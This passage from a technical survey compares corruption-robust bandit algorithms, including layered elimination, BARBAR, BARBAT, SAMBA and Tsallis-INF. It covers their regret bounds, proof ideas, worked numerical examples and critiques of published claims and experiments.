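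The term with C comes from the layers faster than ℓ*, by the same argument as for the fast copy. Because the layers are spaced by powers of two, layer ℓ* matches C to within a factor of 2. The other term comes from layer ℓ* and the slower layers. There are at most log₂ T of these, each with regret of order log(KT/δ)/Δ(a). For pseudo-regret, the factor log(KT/δ) multiplying KC disappears. The paper states both theorems for observed-reward regret, and switching to clean regret does not change the order of the bounds.

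Unlike the KC term in the known-budget bound, the corruption term here depends on the gap, because layer ℓ* needs on the order of 1/Δ² plays to average out sampling noise, and dilution multiplies that time by C. Lykouris and colleagues note that this is why the improvement from C/Δ to C does not extend to their other theorems. If the gap in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.2, with the same budget, layer 10 would need about 27.7 million rounds instead of 7.5 million, and the regret in the proof's worst case would rise from 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

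### Corruption measured arm by arm

With a known budget, the term for arm a can contain that arm's own corruption,

C(a) = Σₜ | r̃(t,a) − r(t,a) |,

or the corresponding total C(a*) for the best arm a*, if that is larger, instead of C. Lykouris and colleagues' Theorem 6 states that the multi-layer race, without any change, satisfies the bound of Theorem 3 with the same replacement.

An attack on the best arm still affects every term. Lykouris and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the standard attack on elimination corrupts only the best arm.

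The paper's one-sentence proof is that the earlier argument only compares an arm with a*. This seems to leave a gap. Suppose the adversary raises the rewards of a third arm until that arm eliminates a* from a fast layer, and then stops. Now a* can no longer eliminate an uncorrupted worse arm that is still in the layer. The worse arm may eliminate the third arm, whose average falls back toward its true mean, and the learner would then keep playing the worse arm until a slower layer eliminates it. Neither C(a) nor C(a*) measures the corruption that caused this. The problem does not arise with a known limit on each arm's corruption, because the third arm's interval would be wide enough to keep it from eliminating a*.

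### Reuse, tests and the price of the product

The layers have been easy to adapt to other problems. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) uses them for a continuous range of arms in which nearby arms have similar rewards. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, adapt both algorithms to maximizing an unknown smooth function from noisy measurements. Their two-speed version also checks for corruption. If the fast copy's upper limit for some option falls below the slow copy's lower limit, both can't be right, so the learner concludes that the data are corrupted and switches permanently to intervals widened using the known C. Under corruption, their regret is still C times a term that grows with T, and they leave open whether this product is necessary in their setting. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019),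 in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extend the layers to problems where each action also affects the situation the learner faces next, and C multiplies the main term in their regret too.

We have learned little about the slow copy from simulations so far. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, ran the two-speed algorithm and BARBAR (Gupta et al., 2019) for 100,000 rounds with C = 3,000. With 6 arms, the two-speed algorithm's average regret was 1,474, compared with 2,011 for BARBAR. With 30 arms it was 12,661, compared with 10,696. But the slow copy runs with probability 1/3,000, so it gets only about 33 of the 100,000 rounds. Even with 6 arms, that is about five plays per arm, far too few to discard any, so the results are in effect those of plain elimination. The two-speed algorithm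 probably did well with 6 arms because the corruption started only at round 25,000, by which time the fast copy could have discarded most of the worse arms.

The product of C and 1/Δ weakens the guarantee most when the gaps are small. Gupta and colleagues consider a standard hard case in which every worse arm has a gap of √(K/T). Without corruption, the best possible regret is of order √(KT). The bound for the multi-layer race becomes K^1.5·C·√T, up to logarithms, so even a constant amount of corruption weakens it. Once C reaches √(T/K), which is about 22,000 for two arms and a billion rounds, the bound is no better than linear in T. Lykouris and colleagues had proved that a learner with logarithmic regret on clean data cannot avoid regret linear in C, but that lower bound does not require C to multiply 1/Δ. A year later, Gupta and colleagues replaced the product with a sum.

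## Never discarding an arm: BARBAR and BARBAT

Layered elimination multiplies C by 1/Δ because a slow layer takes a long time to correct the faster layers' mistakes. BARBAR (Bad Arms get Recourse), an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, avoids those mistakes by never eliminating an arm. It plays the arms that look bad less often, but tries each of them again at every stage. It doesn't need to know C. As in the layered methods, the corruption is weak, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

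### The algorithm

BARBAR divides the rounds into epochs. The learner carries only an estimate Δ̂(a) of each arm's gap from one epoch to the next, and every estimate starts at 1. It also uses the constant λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂T/δ). Epoch m goes as follows.

1. Plan n(a) = λ/Δ̂(a)² plays of each arm.
2. Add up the planned plays to get the length of the epoch, N.
3. In each of the N rounds, draw arm a with probability n(a)/N and play it.
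4. Divide each arm's total reward in this epoch by n(a) to get its average μ̂(a).
5. Take the largest value of μ̂(a) − Δ̂(a)/16 over all arms as the benchmark.
6. Set the new Δ̂(a) to the benchmark minus μ̂(a), or to 2^−m if that is larger.

After λ/Δ̂² plays, the sampling noise in an arm's average is very probably below Δ̂/16, so the benchmark in step 5 is a cautious estimate of the best mean.

Because of the floor of 2^−m in step 6, no arm gets more than λ·4^(m−1) planned plays in epoch m. The arm that set the benchmark gets exactly that many. Epoch m therefore lasts between λ·4^(m−1) and K·λ·4^(m−1) rounds, and there are at most log₂T epochs.

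### Why the corruption adds instead of multiplying

Let C_m be the largest total change that the adversary makes to any one arm's rewards during epoch m. These totals add up to at most C. The learner plays arm a in a random fraction n(a)/N of the rounds, so by dilution it receives about C_m·n(a)/N of the changes to that arm. Step 4 divides by n(a), so the arm's average reward shifts by about C_m/N, regardless of how often the arm is played. A rarely played arm has few samples, but it also receives little corruption. With plain elimination, the shift could be as large as C/n.

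A martingale inequality like the one for the slow copy turns this average into a bound that holds with high probability:

|μ̂(a) − μ(a)| ≤ 2C_m/N_m + Δ̂(a)/16.

The next epoch uses only fresh rewards, so old corruption can affect it only through the plan. If corruption has inflated Δ̂(a), the learner plays a too rarely and its next average is noisier. But that noise is at most a sixteenth of the inflated estimate, so most of the error disappears within one epoch. In the proof, Gupta and colleagues discount corruption by a factor of 8 for each epoch that has passed. They define

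ρ_m = Σ 2C_s / (8^(m−s)·N_s), summed over the epochs s up to m,

and show by induction that the estimate at the end of epoch m satisfies

Δ(a)/2 − 3ρ_m − ¾·2^−m ≤ Δ̂(a) ≤ 2(Δ(a) + 2^−m + ρ_m).

For a worse arm with gap Δ, the lower limit keeps Δ̂ above Δ/32 as long as ρ is below Δ/32, once the floor is well below Δ. The learner then plans at most 1024λ/Δ² plays of the arm per epoch, for a loss of order λ/Δ. Over at most log₂T epochs, this adds up to regret of order λ·log T/Δ.

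If ρ is larger than that, the arm may get the maximum of λ·4^(m−1) plays, but its gap is then at most 32ρ, so each play adds little regret. Each epoch can be four times as long as the one before, while the discount shrinks old corruption by a factor of 8, so the regret that a given epoch's corruption can cause halves each time. Summed over epochs, this regret is at most a constant multiple of C for each arm, whatever its gap, and a constant multiple of KC for all K arms.

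Theorem 1 of the paper combines the two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, BARBAR's clean regret is of order

KC + Σ log T · log(K log T/δ) / Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. For expected regret, Gupta and colleagues set δ = 1/T, which turns the sum into Σ log²(KT)/Δ(a). One of the two logarithms comes from λ. The other is the number of epochs, because the learner starts from scratch in each and has to pay for about λ/Δ² plays of every worse arm again.

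In the hard case where every worse arm has a gap of √(K/T), BARBAR's regret stays at order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the corruption C is at most √(T/K).

### The two arms under BARBAR

For arms A and B, with a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,620. The table shows what happens on clean data if each arm's observed average equals its true mean.

| Epoch | Δ̂ of B at the start | Rounds | Plays of B |
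|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21,200 | 10,600 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 85,000 | 42,500 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 339,800 | 169,900 |
| 4 (unfinished) | 0.184 | 554,000 | 174,500 |

In the first three epochs, the learner treats A and B alike. After epoch 2, for example, the benchmark is 0.7 − 0.5/16 = 0.669, only 0.169 above B's average, so the floor of 0.25 applies to both arms. These three epochs take 446,000 rounds and include about 223,000 plays of B. Epoch 4 would need 992,000 rounds, so the million-round run ends partway through it.

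The regret is about 79,500, compared with 396 for plain elimination and 100,000 for choosing at random. After a billion rounds, it is about 396,000, compared with about 13,200 for the multi-layer race on the same clean data. The proof's constants are looser still, so even with C = 0, its regret bound falls below the trivial 0.2·T only after about 20 billion rounds.

Corruption hardly changes these numbers. The 222 units that made plain elimination fail can shift an average in epoch 1 by at most 0.021, so both estimates stay at the floor and the learner's plan does not change. An adversary with 1,000 units does best to save them for epoch 3. By the error bound, they could then lower B's estimated gap from 0.184 to 0.173, which adds about 3,200 to the regret.

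### A lower bound from swapped rewards

The example from Lykouris and colleagues, in which two arms look identical for C rounds, showed that clean regret must grow at least linearly in C. Gupta and colleagues give a version with a simpler adversary that needs no knowledge of the learner. One arm's true reward is always 1 and the other's is always 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if the coin lands heads.

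A swap changes both rewards by 1, so the expected corruption is C. During these rounds, each arm gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, so no algorithm can tell them apart. If the better arm is chosen at random, any learner plays the worse arm in half of these rounds on average. Its expected clean regret is then C, twice as much as in the earlier example. This holds for any C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C in advance.

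Exp3's guarantee on the observed rewards is consistent with this bound. In a swapped round, the worse arm gives the reward, so a learner that guesses gains about as much in those rounds as it loses in the others. The lower bound of order C still applies if regret covers only the uncorrupted rounds.

### How one epoch can cost K times its corruption

The upper bound on BARBAR's regret is of order KC, and the lower bound is of order C. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR does incur regret of order KC.

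Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. On clean data, the estimated gaps of the worse arms stay close to 1, so each of them gets only about λ plays per epoch. Nearly all the rounds go to the best arm, and epoch m lasts about λ·4^(m−1) rounds.

Now the adversary sets the best arm's reward to 0 throughout one late epoch c, so the total corruption equals the length of that epoch. All the averages are 0, so every estimated gap drops to the floor of 2^−c and the learner can no longer tell the arms apart. It plans λ·4^c plays of every arm for the next epoch, which makes that epoch K times as long as it would be without the corruption.

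With ten arms, a billion rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 12,700. The adversary needs 13.1 million units of corruption for epoch 6. Epoch 7 then lasts 519 million rounds instead of 52 million, and the algorithm plays the nine worse arms in 467 million of those rounds. Each of these plays adds 1 to the regret, so the regret is about 36 times the corruption.

The damage is so large because the adversary controls the length of the next epoch. Clean epochs are short, so the adversary can corrupt one with little total corruption, and the next epoch is then long.

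### What extra knowledge buys

Gupta and colleagues also describe several cases in which the factor K disappears. In one, the learner knows C and eliminates arms in epochs, adding extra plays in each epoch of the arm that did best in the previous one. These plays increase N, which reduces the shift of 2C/N for every arm, although only one arm is played more.

The paper gives the required length of epoch m as order C + 2^m·log(K/δ). This appears to be a slip, since the shift would then stay constant instead of falling to the intended 2^−m. An epoch 2^m times as long is enough. Corruption then accounts for about 2^m·C of the plays in the padding, but the previous winner's gap is at most of order 2^−m, so these plays add about C to the regret in each epoch. Over all epochs until the learner has discarded every worse arm, they add order C·log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. The total regret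 is therefore of order C + Σ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithms.

This is consistent with the lower bound of order KC that Wang and colleagues proved for strong corruption. An adversary that sees the chosen arm can use its whole budget on the few plays of one arm, and adding plays of another arm to the epoch does not reduce the effect of that corruption.

If the learner knows the smallest gap instead, it can play the previous winner 4^m times in epoch m and each other arm λ/Δ² times. If it knows the best mean μ*, it can use μ* as a benchmark that the adversary cannot distort. Both variants have regret of order C plus the usual terms, up to logarithms. Gupta and colleagues took these cases as a sign that the factor K might not be necessary in general, but left the question open.

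### BARBAT: fixed epoch lengths

BARBAT (Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust), from Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, takes control of the epoch length away from the adversary. Epoch m always lasts

N_m = K·λ_m·4^(m−1)

rounds, rounded up, whatever the learner has observed. Up to the change in λ, this is the longest that BARBAR would ever make it. Every arm except one gets λ_m/Δ̂(a)² planned plays, as before. The exception is the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch, which gets all the plays that are left over.

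When the adversary from the earlier example sets the best arm's reward to 0 for a whole epoch, BARBAT still loses all its information about the arms and plays them about equally in the next epoch. But the corrupted epoch is about K times as long as in BARBAR, so the attack needs about K times as much corruption. The next epoch is at most 14/3 times as long as the corrupted one, so the loss there is at most about 4.7 times the corruption, regardless of the number of arms.

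Trusting the apparent best arm is risky because it may be a worse arm. If corruption made it look best, its gap is at most a constant multiple of ρ, and since only one arm gets the spare plays, the total loss is of order C rather than KC. Chance can also make a worse arm look best while the averages are still rough, but with high probability this can happen to an arm with gap Δ only in roughly the first log₂(8/Δ) epochs.

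The proof also needs a smaller probability of error in later epochs, since a wrong choice there costs more. BARBAT therefore replaces δ with a value δ_m that falls roughly as 1/4^m and never exceeds 1/N_m. Even if a failed epoch counts as fully corrupted, it adds at most 1 to the expected total. The choice of δ_m doesn't involve T, so the learner need not know the horizon. (BARBAT also caps each average at 1. BARBAR divides by the planned number of plays instead of the actual number, so its averages can exceed 1.)

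With Δ for the smallest positive gap, Hu and Chen prove that the expected clean regret is of order

C + Σ log T · log(KT)/Δ(a) + K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ.

The last term comes from trusting arms that look good early on by luck. It does not grow with T, and Hu and Chen leave it out when they compare BARBAT with other algorithms, but it can be the largest term for a long time. For example, suppose there are 100 arms, one with a gap of 0.01 and 98 with a gap of 0.5. If we ignore the constants, after a million rounds the sum is about 75,000 and the last term is about 424,000. The sum becomes larger only after about 10¹⁵ rounds.

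For arms A and B, BARBAT's smaller constants lower the regret. In a million rounds of clean data, it finishes four epochs and plays B about 232,000 times, for a regret of about 46,500, compared with BARBAR's 79,500. Its regret is still twice that of a learner that widens its intervals to allow for 10,000 units of corruption.

### Who removed the factor K

Hu and Chen say that BARBAT answers the open question about K. But their comparison includes earlier bounds without a factor of K, which hold under different conditions.

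Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF has regret of order C plus a single logarithm per arm, which is better than BARBAT. It solves a small optimization problem in every round, and its guarantee assumes that only one arm is best. Jin, Liu and Luo later removed that assumption. (These algorithms' original bounds are for observed-reward regret, and switching to clean regret adds the term C.)

In 2021, Junyan Liu, Shuai Li and Dapeng Li gave an epoch-based method for several cooperating learners. Its corruption term grows with the number of learners but has no factor of K, and for one learner it is just C. Ghaffari and colleagues (2024) reduced the corruption term for cooperating learners and already used fixed epoch lengths. Both bounds contain K·log²T/Δ, as if every suboptimal arm had the smallest gap. BARBAT mainly improves on them by using each arm's own gap in the term that grows with T.

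Liu and colleagues also credit CBARBAR, a 2021 algorithm by Xu and Li, with a bound of order C + Σ log²T/Δ(a), which is BARBAT's bound without the last term. Hu and Chen omit CBARBAR from their comparison, so their claim to have settled the question looks too strong.

| Algorithm | Order of clean regret | Conditions and cost |
|---|---|---|
| BARBAR (2019) | KC + Σ log²T/Δ(a) | Needs T |
| Tsallis-INF (2021) | C + Σ log T/Δ(a) | One best arm; an optimization problem per round |
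| Liu, Li and Li (2021), one learner | C + K·log²T/Δ | Smallest gap counts for every arm |
| CBARBAR (2021) | C + Σ log²T/Δ(a) | Designed for choosing sets of arms |
| Ghaffari et al. (2024), one learner | C + K·log²T/Δ | Fixed epochs, one δ for all of them |
| BARBAT (2025) | C + Σ log T·log(KT)/Δ(a) + K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ | Fixed epochs; does not need T |

### Batches, teams and graphs

BARBAT changes its plan only between epochs, which makes it easy to adapt to problems where feedback arrives late or several learners share the work. With V cooperating agents, all follow the same plan and broadcast their totals at the end of each epoch. Each agent's regret is then of order C/V + Σ log²T/(V·Δ(a)), again without the last term, where C counts the corruption of all the agents' rewards. In the batched problem, the learner sees its rewards only at the end of each of L batches. About log T batches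 are enough to run BARBAT unchanged. With fewer, C is multiplied by T^(1/(L+3)), which is about 5.6 for five batches and a million rounds, and the remaining terms grow by a factor of about T^(4/(L+3)), or 1,000. Hu and Chen's lower bound for batches is smaller, and they leave open whether the gap can be closed. In graph bandits, playing one arm also reveals the rewards of its neighbors, so the sum of 1/Δ(a) needs to include only some of the arms. If the learner has to choose d arms in each round, the corruption term becomes dC.

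The published experiments mostly test these extensions. In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, the later conference version, Hu and Chen tested ten cooperating agents with 12 or 16 arms and budgets of 2,000 and 5,000, over 50,000 rounds and 50 trials. BARBAT had the lowest regret per agent, and its regret rose least when the budget increased. Of its three competitors, only the algorithm of Ghaffari and colleagues also shared data between agents. BARBAR and an algorithm related to Tsallis-INF ran separately on each agent, so the comparison with them mostly measures the value of cooperation. With the constants from the theorem, BARBAT would finish only two epochs in 50,000 rounds, and it plays all the arms equally in the first.

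### SAMBA: one logarithm less, but a step size to choose

BARBAR and BARBAT have a factor of log²T in their regret even on clean data because they estimate every arm from scratch in each epoch. Liu and colleagues remove one logarithm with SAMBA, a policy-gradient algorithm that Walton and Denisov designed for clean rewards. The learner keeps only a probability p(a) for each arm, starting at 1/K, and draws its arm from these probabilities. It uses no epochs, averages or confidence intervals.

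The arm with the highest probability is the leader. When the learner plays another arm a and gets reward R, it raises p(a) by α·p(a)·R, where α is a fixed step size. When it plays the leader, it lowers the probability of every other arm a by α·p(a)²·R/p(leader). The leader's probability takes up the difference in both cases. On average, p(a) changes per round by

α·p(a)²·(μ(a) − μ(leader)),

so an arm loses probability if it is worse than the leader and gains if it is better.

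A corrupted reward changes the probabilities once and has no further influence, because the learner does not store it. Liu and colleagues show that when the best arm leads with probability at least one half, undoing a corruption of size c takes about 4c/Δ rounds on average. Their bound on clean regret is of order

K·log T/Δ + C/Δ.

Their adversary changes the arms' means rather than individual rewards, and does so without seeing the chosen arm. C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's mean.

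The guarantee requires α < Δ/(μ* − Δ), so choosing α requires some prior knowledge of the smallest gap, Δ. A positive lower bound is enough, since any α up to Δ meets the condition. For arms A and B, α must be below 0.4. This requirement can increase regret more than the bound suggests, because the term K·log T/Δ treats α as a constant. On clean data the underlying result is K·log T/(αΔ), and since a small gap requires a small α, the regret grows with 1/Δ².

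Liu and colleagues call SAMBA asymptotically optimal, which is true for a fixed problem as T and C grow. But its regret bound divides C by the gap Δ, a dependence that BARBAR had removed. At a gap of 0.01, SAMBA's corruption term is 100 times as large as BARBAT's, ignoring constants.

In simulations, SAMBA did better than its bound. The table gives average regrets from the runs in which Liu and colleagues also tested the two-speed algorithm. Each run had 100,000 rounds and C = 3,000.

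| Algorithm | 6 arms | 10 arms | 30 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 1,055 | 3,534 |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 3,599 | 10,696 |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,285 | 14,644 |
| Mirror descent | 2,038 | 3,323 | 10,189 |

CBARBAR has the better guarantee but had higher regret than BARBAR in all three cases. With eight arms, BARBAR did worse than CBARBAR. Its regret was 8,814, far above its results for six and ten arms, and the paper does not explain why.

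These runs can't have used the theorem's λ for BARBAR, because with six arms the first epoch alone would take more than 41,000 rounds, choosing every arm with equal probability, and the regret would be many times 2,011. The results therefore compare tuned versions of the algorithms, and the constants probably matter more than the factor K. SAMBA's α may also have been outside the range its theorem covers. If the 30 means were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the theorem would require α to be below about 0.036, but the only value the paper gives is 0.05.

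In another test with nine arms, SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, but its lead shrank as the corruption increased. SAMBA took 2.3 seconds per run, compared with 0.7 for BARBAR. Mirror descent, the family of methods that includes Tsallis-INF, took 1,733 seconds because it solved an optimization problem in every round.

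## Tsallis-INF: robustness without confidence intervals

BARBAR, BARBAT and the elimination methods all assume mostly stochastic rewards and add protection against an adversary. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, instead started from an algorithm for arbitrary rewards and proved that it also has logarithmic regret on clean data. Its regret guarantee changes gradually from the stochastic to the adversarial one as corruption increases. The algorithm uses no epochs, layers or confidence intervals, and the learner doesn't need to know C or T. The corruption is weak, and C is again the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

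Bubeck (2019), in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, recalls that he and Audibert introduced Tsallis-INF in 2009 to remove a logarithmic factor from Exp3's regret on adversarial rewards. In 2012 he and Slivkins built a separate algorithm to do well on both clean and adversarial rewards. It concentrated on the arms that looked good, but kept sampling the others often enough to detect an adversary. Bubeck calls it "truly surprising" that the 2009 algorithm turned out to have better guarantees in both cases without checking for an adversary.

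### Estimated losses and square roots

Tsallis-INF works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. For each arm a, the learner keeps an estimate L̂(a), initially 0, of the total loss it would have had so far by always playing a. Round t goes as follows.

1. Choose the probabilities p(a) that maximize −Σ p(a)·L̂(a) + 2√t · Σ √p(a).
2. Draw an arm from these probabilities, play it and observe its loss ℓ.
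3. Add ℓ/p(a) to the estimate of the arm just played, and leave the other estimates as they are.

Step 3 is called importance weighting. If an arm has probability 1/50, the learner sees its loss in one round out of 50 on average and counts it 50 times. The estimate therefore grows on average by the arm's loss in each round.

In step 1, the first sum favors arms with low estimated losses. The second sum, the regularizer, is largest when all the probabilities are equal, so it keeps the learner from settling on one arm too early. Its weight grows only with √t, while the differences between the estimated losses grow with t, so it gradually loses influence. Up to constants, the sum of square roots is the Tsallis entropy with power ½, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. (INF stands for "implicitly normalized forecaster".)

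The maximum has a simple form,

p(a) = t / (L̂(a) − x)²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With arms A and B, whose mean rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, B's estimated loss pulls ahead by 0.2 per round on average. The probability of B is then close to 1/(Δ²t), or 25/t, which is about 1 in 400 at round 10,000 and 1 in 40,000 at round one million. Summed over all rounds, this gives about log T/Δ² plays of B, the same order as elimination. Zimmert and Seldin show that with any power other than ½, the regularizer would have to depend on the unknown gaps to produce this rate.

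Confidence intervals would help little here. When B's probability is near 1/(Δ²t), rare but heavily weighted observations make L̂(B) fluctuate on the same order as the difference between the two arms, so the standard inequalities can't establish that A is better.

### The attack on arm A again

Suppose the adversary sets A's reward to 0 in each of the first 317 rounds, for a total corruption of about 222, the same amount that made plain elimination discard A permanently. Under Tsallis-INF, A's estimated loss grows by 1 per round during the attack and B's by 0.5, so by the end A's exceeds B's by about 158. The probability of playing A has dropped to about 1 in 100.

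But the learner still plays A sometimes, and each of those plays now has a weight of about 100. On average, the difference shrinks by 0.2 per round, so A catches up after another 793 rounds, around round 1,110. Even if the learner played B the whole time, its clean regret by then would be only 222.

Importance weighting has the same effect as dilution does in BARBAR. A change to the reward of a rarely played arm gets a large weight if the learner observes it, but the learner seldom does. In expectation, the change moves the arm's estimate only by its own size. This holds only if the adversary commits to its corruptions before the learner draws an arm. An adversary that could see the chosen arm first would alter only the rewards with large weights.

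### The self-bounding argument

The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on R, the pseudo-regret on the observed rewards. It does not need to show that the learner ever identifies the best arm.

The upper limit holds for any rewards at all. If pₜ(a) is the average probability of arm a in round t, then

R ≤ b · Σₜ Σₐ √( pₜ(a)/t ) + smaller terms,

where b is a constant and the inner sum leaves out the best arm. Part of this regret comes from the noise in the estimates and part from the regularizer's pull toward equal probabilities. Since the K square roots in a round add up to at most √K, R is at most 2b√(KT) whatever the adversary does.

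On clean data, R is also equal to the sum of Δ(a)·pₜ(a) over all rounds and worse arms. Regret is thus proportional to the number of plays of worse arms, but by the upper limit it can grow only with the square root of that number. Both can be true only if the learner rarely plays those arms. Bubeck's version of the calculation uses the inequality

b√(p/t) ≤ ½ ( Δp + b²/(Δt) ).

The first term on the right sums to R/2 over rounds and arms. Subtracting this from both sides shows that R is of order b² Σ log T/Δ(a).

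Corruption weakens the equality to an inequality. Let Q be the sum of Δ(a)·pₜ(a), which is the expected clean regret. In each round, the adversary can shift the observed difference between two arms by at most twice the largest change, so over the whole run

R ≥ Q − 2C.

Zimmert and Seldin call a condition of this form, with any constant in place of 2C, a self-bounding constraint. To use it, take any λ between 0 and 1, and add and subtract λR:

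R = (1 + λ)R − λR ≤ (1 + λ)·(upper limit) − λQ + 2λC.

Each worse arm now contributes at most 2b√(p/t) − λΔp in round t. This expression is largest at p = b²/(λ²Δ²t), where it equals b²/(λΔt). Adding up over rounds and arms, and writing S for b² Σ log T/Δ(a), gives

R ≤ S/λ + 2λC, up to smaller terms.

With λ = 1, the bound is S + 2C. If 2C is larger than S, the best choice is λ = √(S/(2C)), which gives 2√(2SC). The learner does not need to choose λ because it appears only in the proof.

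The square root is easiest to see with two arms. Suppose the learner plays arm B n times. The upper limit is then about b√(n log T), and the lower limit is Δn − 2C. When C is large, both can hold only if n is at most about 2C/Δ. Substituting this value into the upper limit gives regret of order √(C log T/Δ).

The constraint also covers rewards that drift. If all arms become better or worse together, so that the gaps stay the same, it holds with constant 0 even though no arm has a fixed distribution. The constraint is less useful for the contamination model of Seldin and Slivkins, in which the adversary may alter a number of rewards proportional to the time elapsed. Zimmert and Seldin leave open whether Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret in this model, after finding an error in their earlier proof.

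### The bound in numbers

The published constants are small enough to give useful bounds in the running example. The table shows these bounds for arms A and B over a million rounds. The clean-regret column adds 2C to the previous column, and the last column repeats the limit for elimination with widened intervals, which requires knowing C.

| Budget C | Observed-reward regret, Tsallis-INF | Clean regret, Tsallis-INF | Regret, widened intervals |
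|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406 | 406 | 1,585 |
| 100 | 606 | 806 | 2,315 |
| 1,000 | 1,717 | 3,717 | 7,432 |
| 10,000 | 5,290 | 25,290 | 48,793 |

Tsallis-INF has a smaller regret bound than widened confidence intervals at every corruption budget, but its bounds apply only to average regret over runs under weak corruption. The bounds for widened intervals hold in 99% of runs and also under strong corruption.

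For arbitrary rewards, the bound on observed-reward regret is 4√(KT) + 1, or about 5,658 here. Once C exceeds about 11,500, this bound is the smaller of the two, so further corruption no longer raises the guarantee. Lykouris and colleagues had sketched a way to get some of this protection by combining their layers with an algorithm by Auer and Chiang. The learner would choose an exponent a below ½ in advance, and its pseudo-regret, ignoring logarithms, would be of order C for corruption up to T^a and of order T^(½+a) beyond that. Tsallis-INF needs no such choice, and its bound stays of order √(KT) at any level of corruption.

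A variant of the algorithm uses less noisy loss estimates. Unless an arm's probability is very small, the learner subtracts ½ from its observed loss before dividing by the probability, and then adds ½ back to every such arm's estimate. This reduces the leading term on clean data from 4 log T/Δ(a) to log T/Δ(a), which is within a factor of 2 of the best possible for small gaps when the means are near ½. But the variant's bound also contains 28K log T, so for arms A and B it is 896 instead of 406. The variant has the better bound when gaps are small, and it also performed better in simulations.

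### A smaller logarithm

Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, tightened the bound without changing the algorithm. The original proof maximizes each arm's contribution separately, which allows the probabilities in a round to add up to more than 1, and chooses λ afterward. Masoudian and Seldin keep the probabilities within their limit and optimize them together with λ. If H is the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the worse arms, the corruption term goes from order √(CH log T) to order

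√( CH · log( KT/(CH) ) ).

The logarithm now shrinks as corruption grows, and the bound for arbitrary rewards follows from the same calculation when C is large. The improvement is greatest when C is close to proportional to T, where it is a factor of order √(log T/log log T).

In the running example with C = 10,000, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 2.3. The full bound for the low-noise variant falls by a smaller proportion, from 3,477 to 2,899, because other terms make up much of it. Masoudian and Seldin's bound for arbitrary rewards is 2,903, so at this budget, knowing that 99% of the rounds are clean hardly improves the guarantee.

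### When several arms tie for best

The original proof assumes that exactly one arm is best before corruption. It uses the negative term −λΔp to offset each arm's square-root term, but −λΔp is zero for an arm with a gap of zero. The proof can leave one best arm out of the sum, because √p·(1 − p) is at most 1 − p, the total probability of the other arms, but it can't also leave out another arm tied for best.

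Zimmert and Seldin suspected that only the proof required this assumption. They ran 1,000 simulations with one worse arm, whose mean loss was 9/16, and a growing number of best arms with mean loss 7/16. Regret fell as they added best arms.

Ito (2021) confirmed that the same algorithm works when arms tie for best. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023) reports that Ito's bound includes an extra term for how much the adversary makes the tied arms differ. This term is 0 on clean data but can be as large as C under corruption, so with ties the proved bound on observed-reward regret can again be linear in C.

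Jin and colleagues removed the assumption for several other regularizers by using a separate learning rate for each arm. Their bounds include the same extra term and a U/Δ term, where U is the number of tied best arms and Δ is the smallest positive gap. The U/Δ term grows with U, whereas the regret of Tsallis-INF fell as U increased in the simulations, so their analysis may still be loose.

### The apparent conflict with the 2018 lower bound

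A bound of order √(SC) seems to contradict Theorem 4 of Lykouris and colleagues. The theorem applies to any algorithm whose pseudo-regret on clean two-armed problems is at most a constant times log T/Δ, and Tsallis-INF satisfies this condition. For any such algorithm and any exponents ε < ε′ between 0 and 1, there is a budget C between T^ε and T^ε′ and a corrupted problem on which the algorithm's regret is of order C with constant probability.

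The proof starts with clean data, where arm 1 has mean ½ − Δ and arm 2 has mean ½. An algorithm with logarithmic regret plays arm 1 only about log T/Δ² times over all T rounds. The proof divides the rounds from T^ε to T^ε′ into stretches, each twice as long as everything before it. There are about log T stretches, so in at least one the algorithm plays arm 1 only a constant number of times on average. This stretch runs from some round C to round 3C.

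Suppose that arm 1's true mean is ½ + Δ and that the adversary lowers it to ½ − Δ for the first C rounds. After round C, arm 1 is better, but the algorithm tries it so rarely that, with some fixed probability, it keeps playing arm 2 almost all the time until round 3C. It then loses about 2ΔC relative to arm 1, which is more than the at most ΔC it gained over arm 1 in the first C rounds.

The theorem applies to individual runs, whereas the bound for Tsallis-INF is on pseudo-regret. With Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000, consider two runs that play arm 2 for the first 10,000 rounds. The first run then switches immediately to arm 1. It has collected about 1,000 more reward than arm 1 would have, so its regret is about −1,000. The second run switches only at round 30,000 and has regret of about +1,000. If the two runs are equally likely, their average regret is about zero. Pseudo-regret can therefore stay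 at order √(SC) even if a fixed share of runs have regret of order C.

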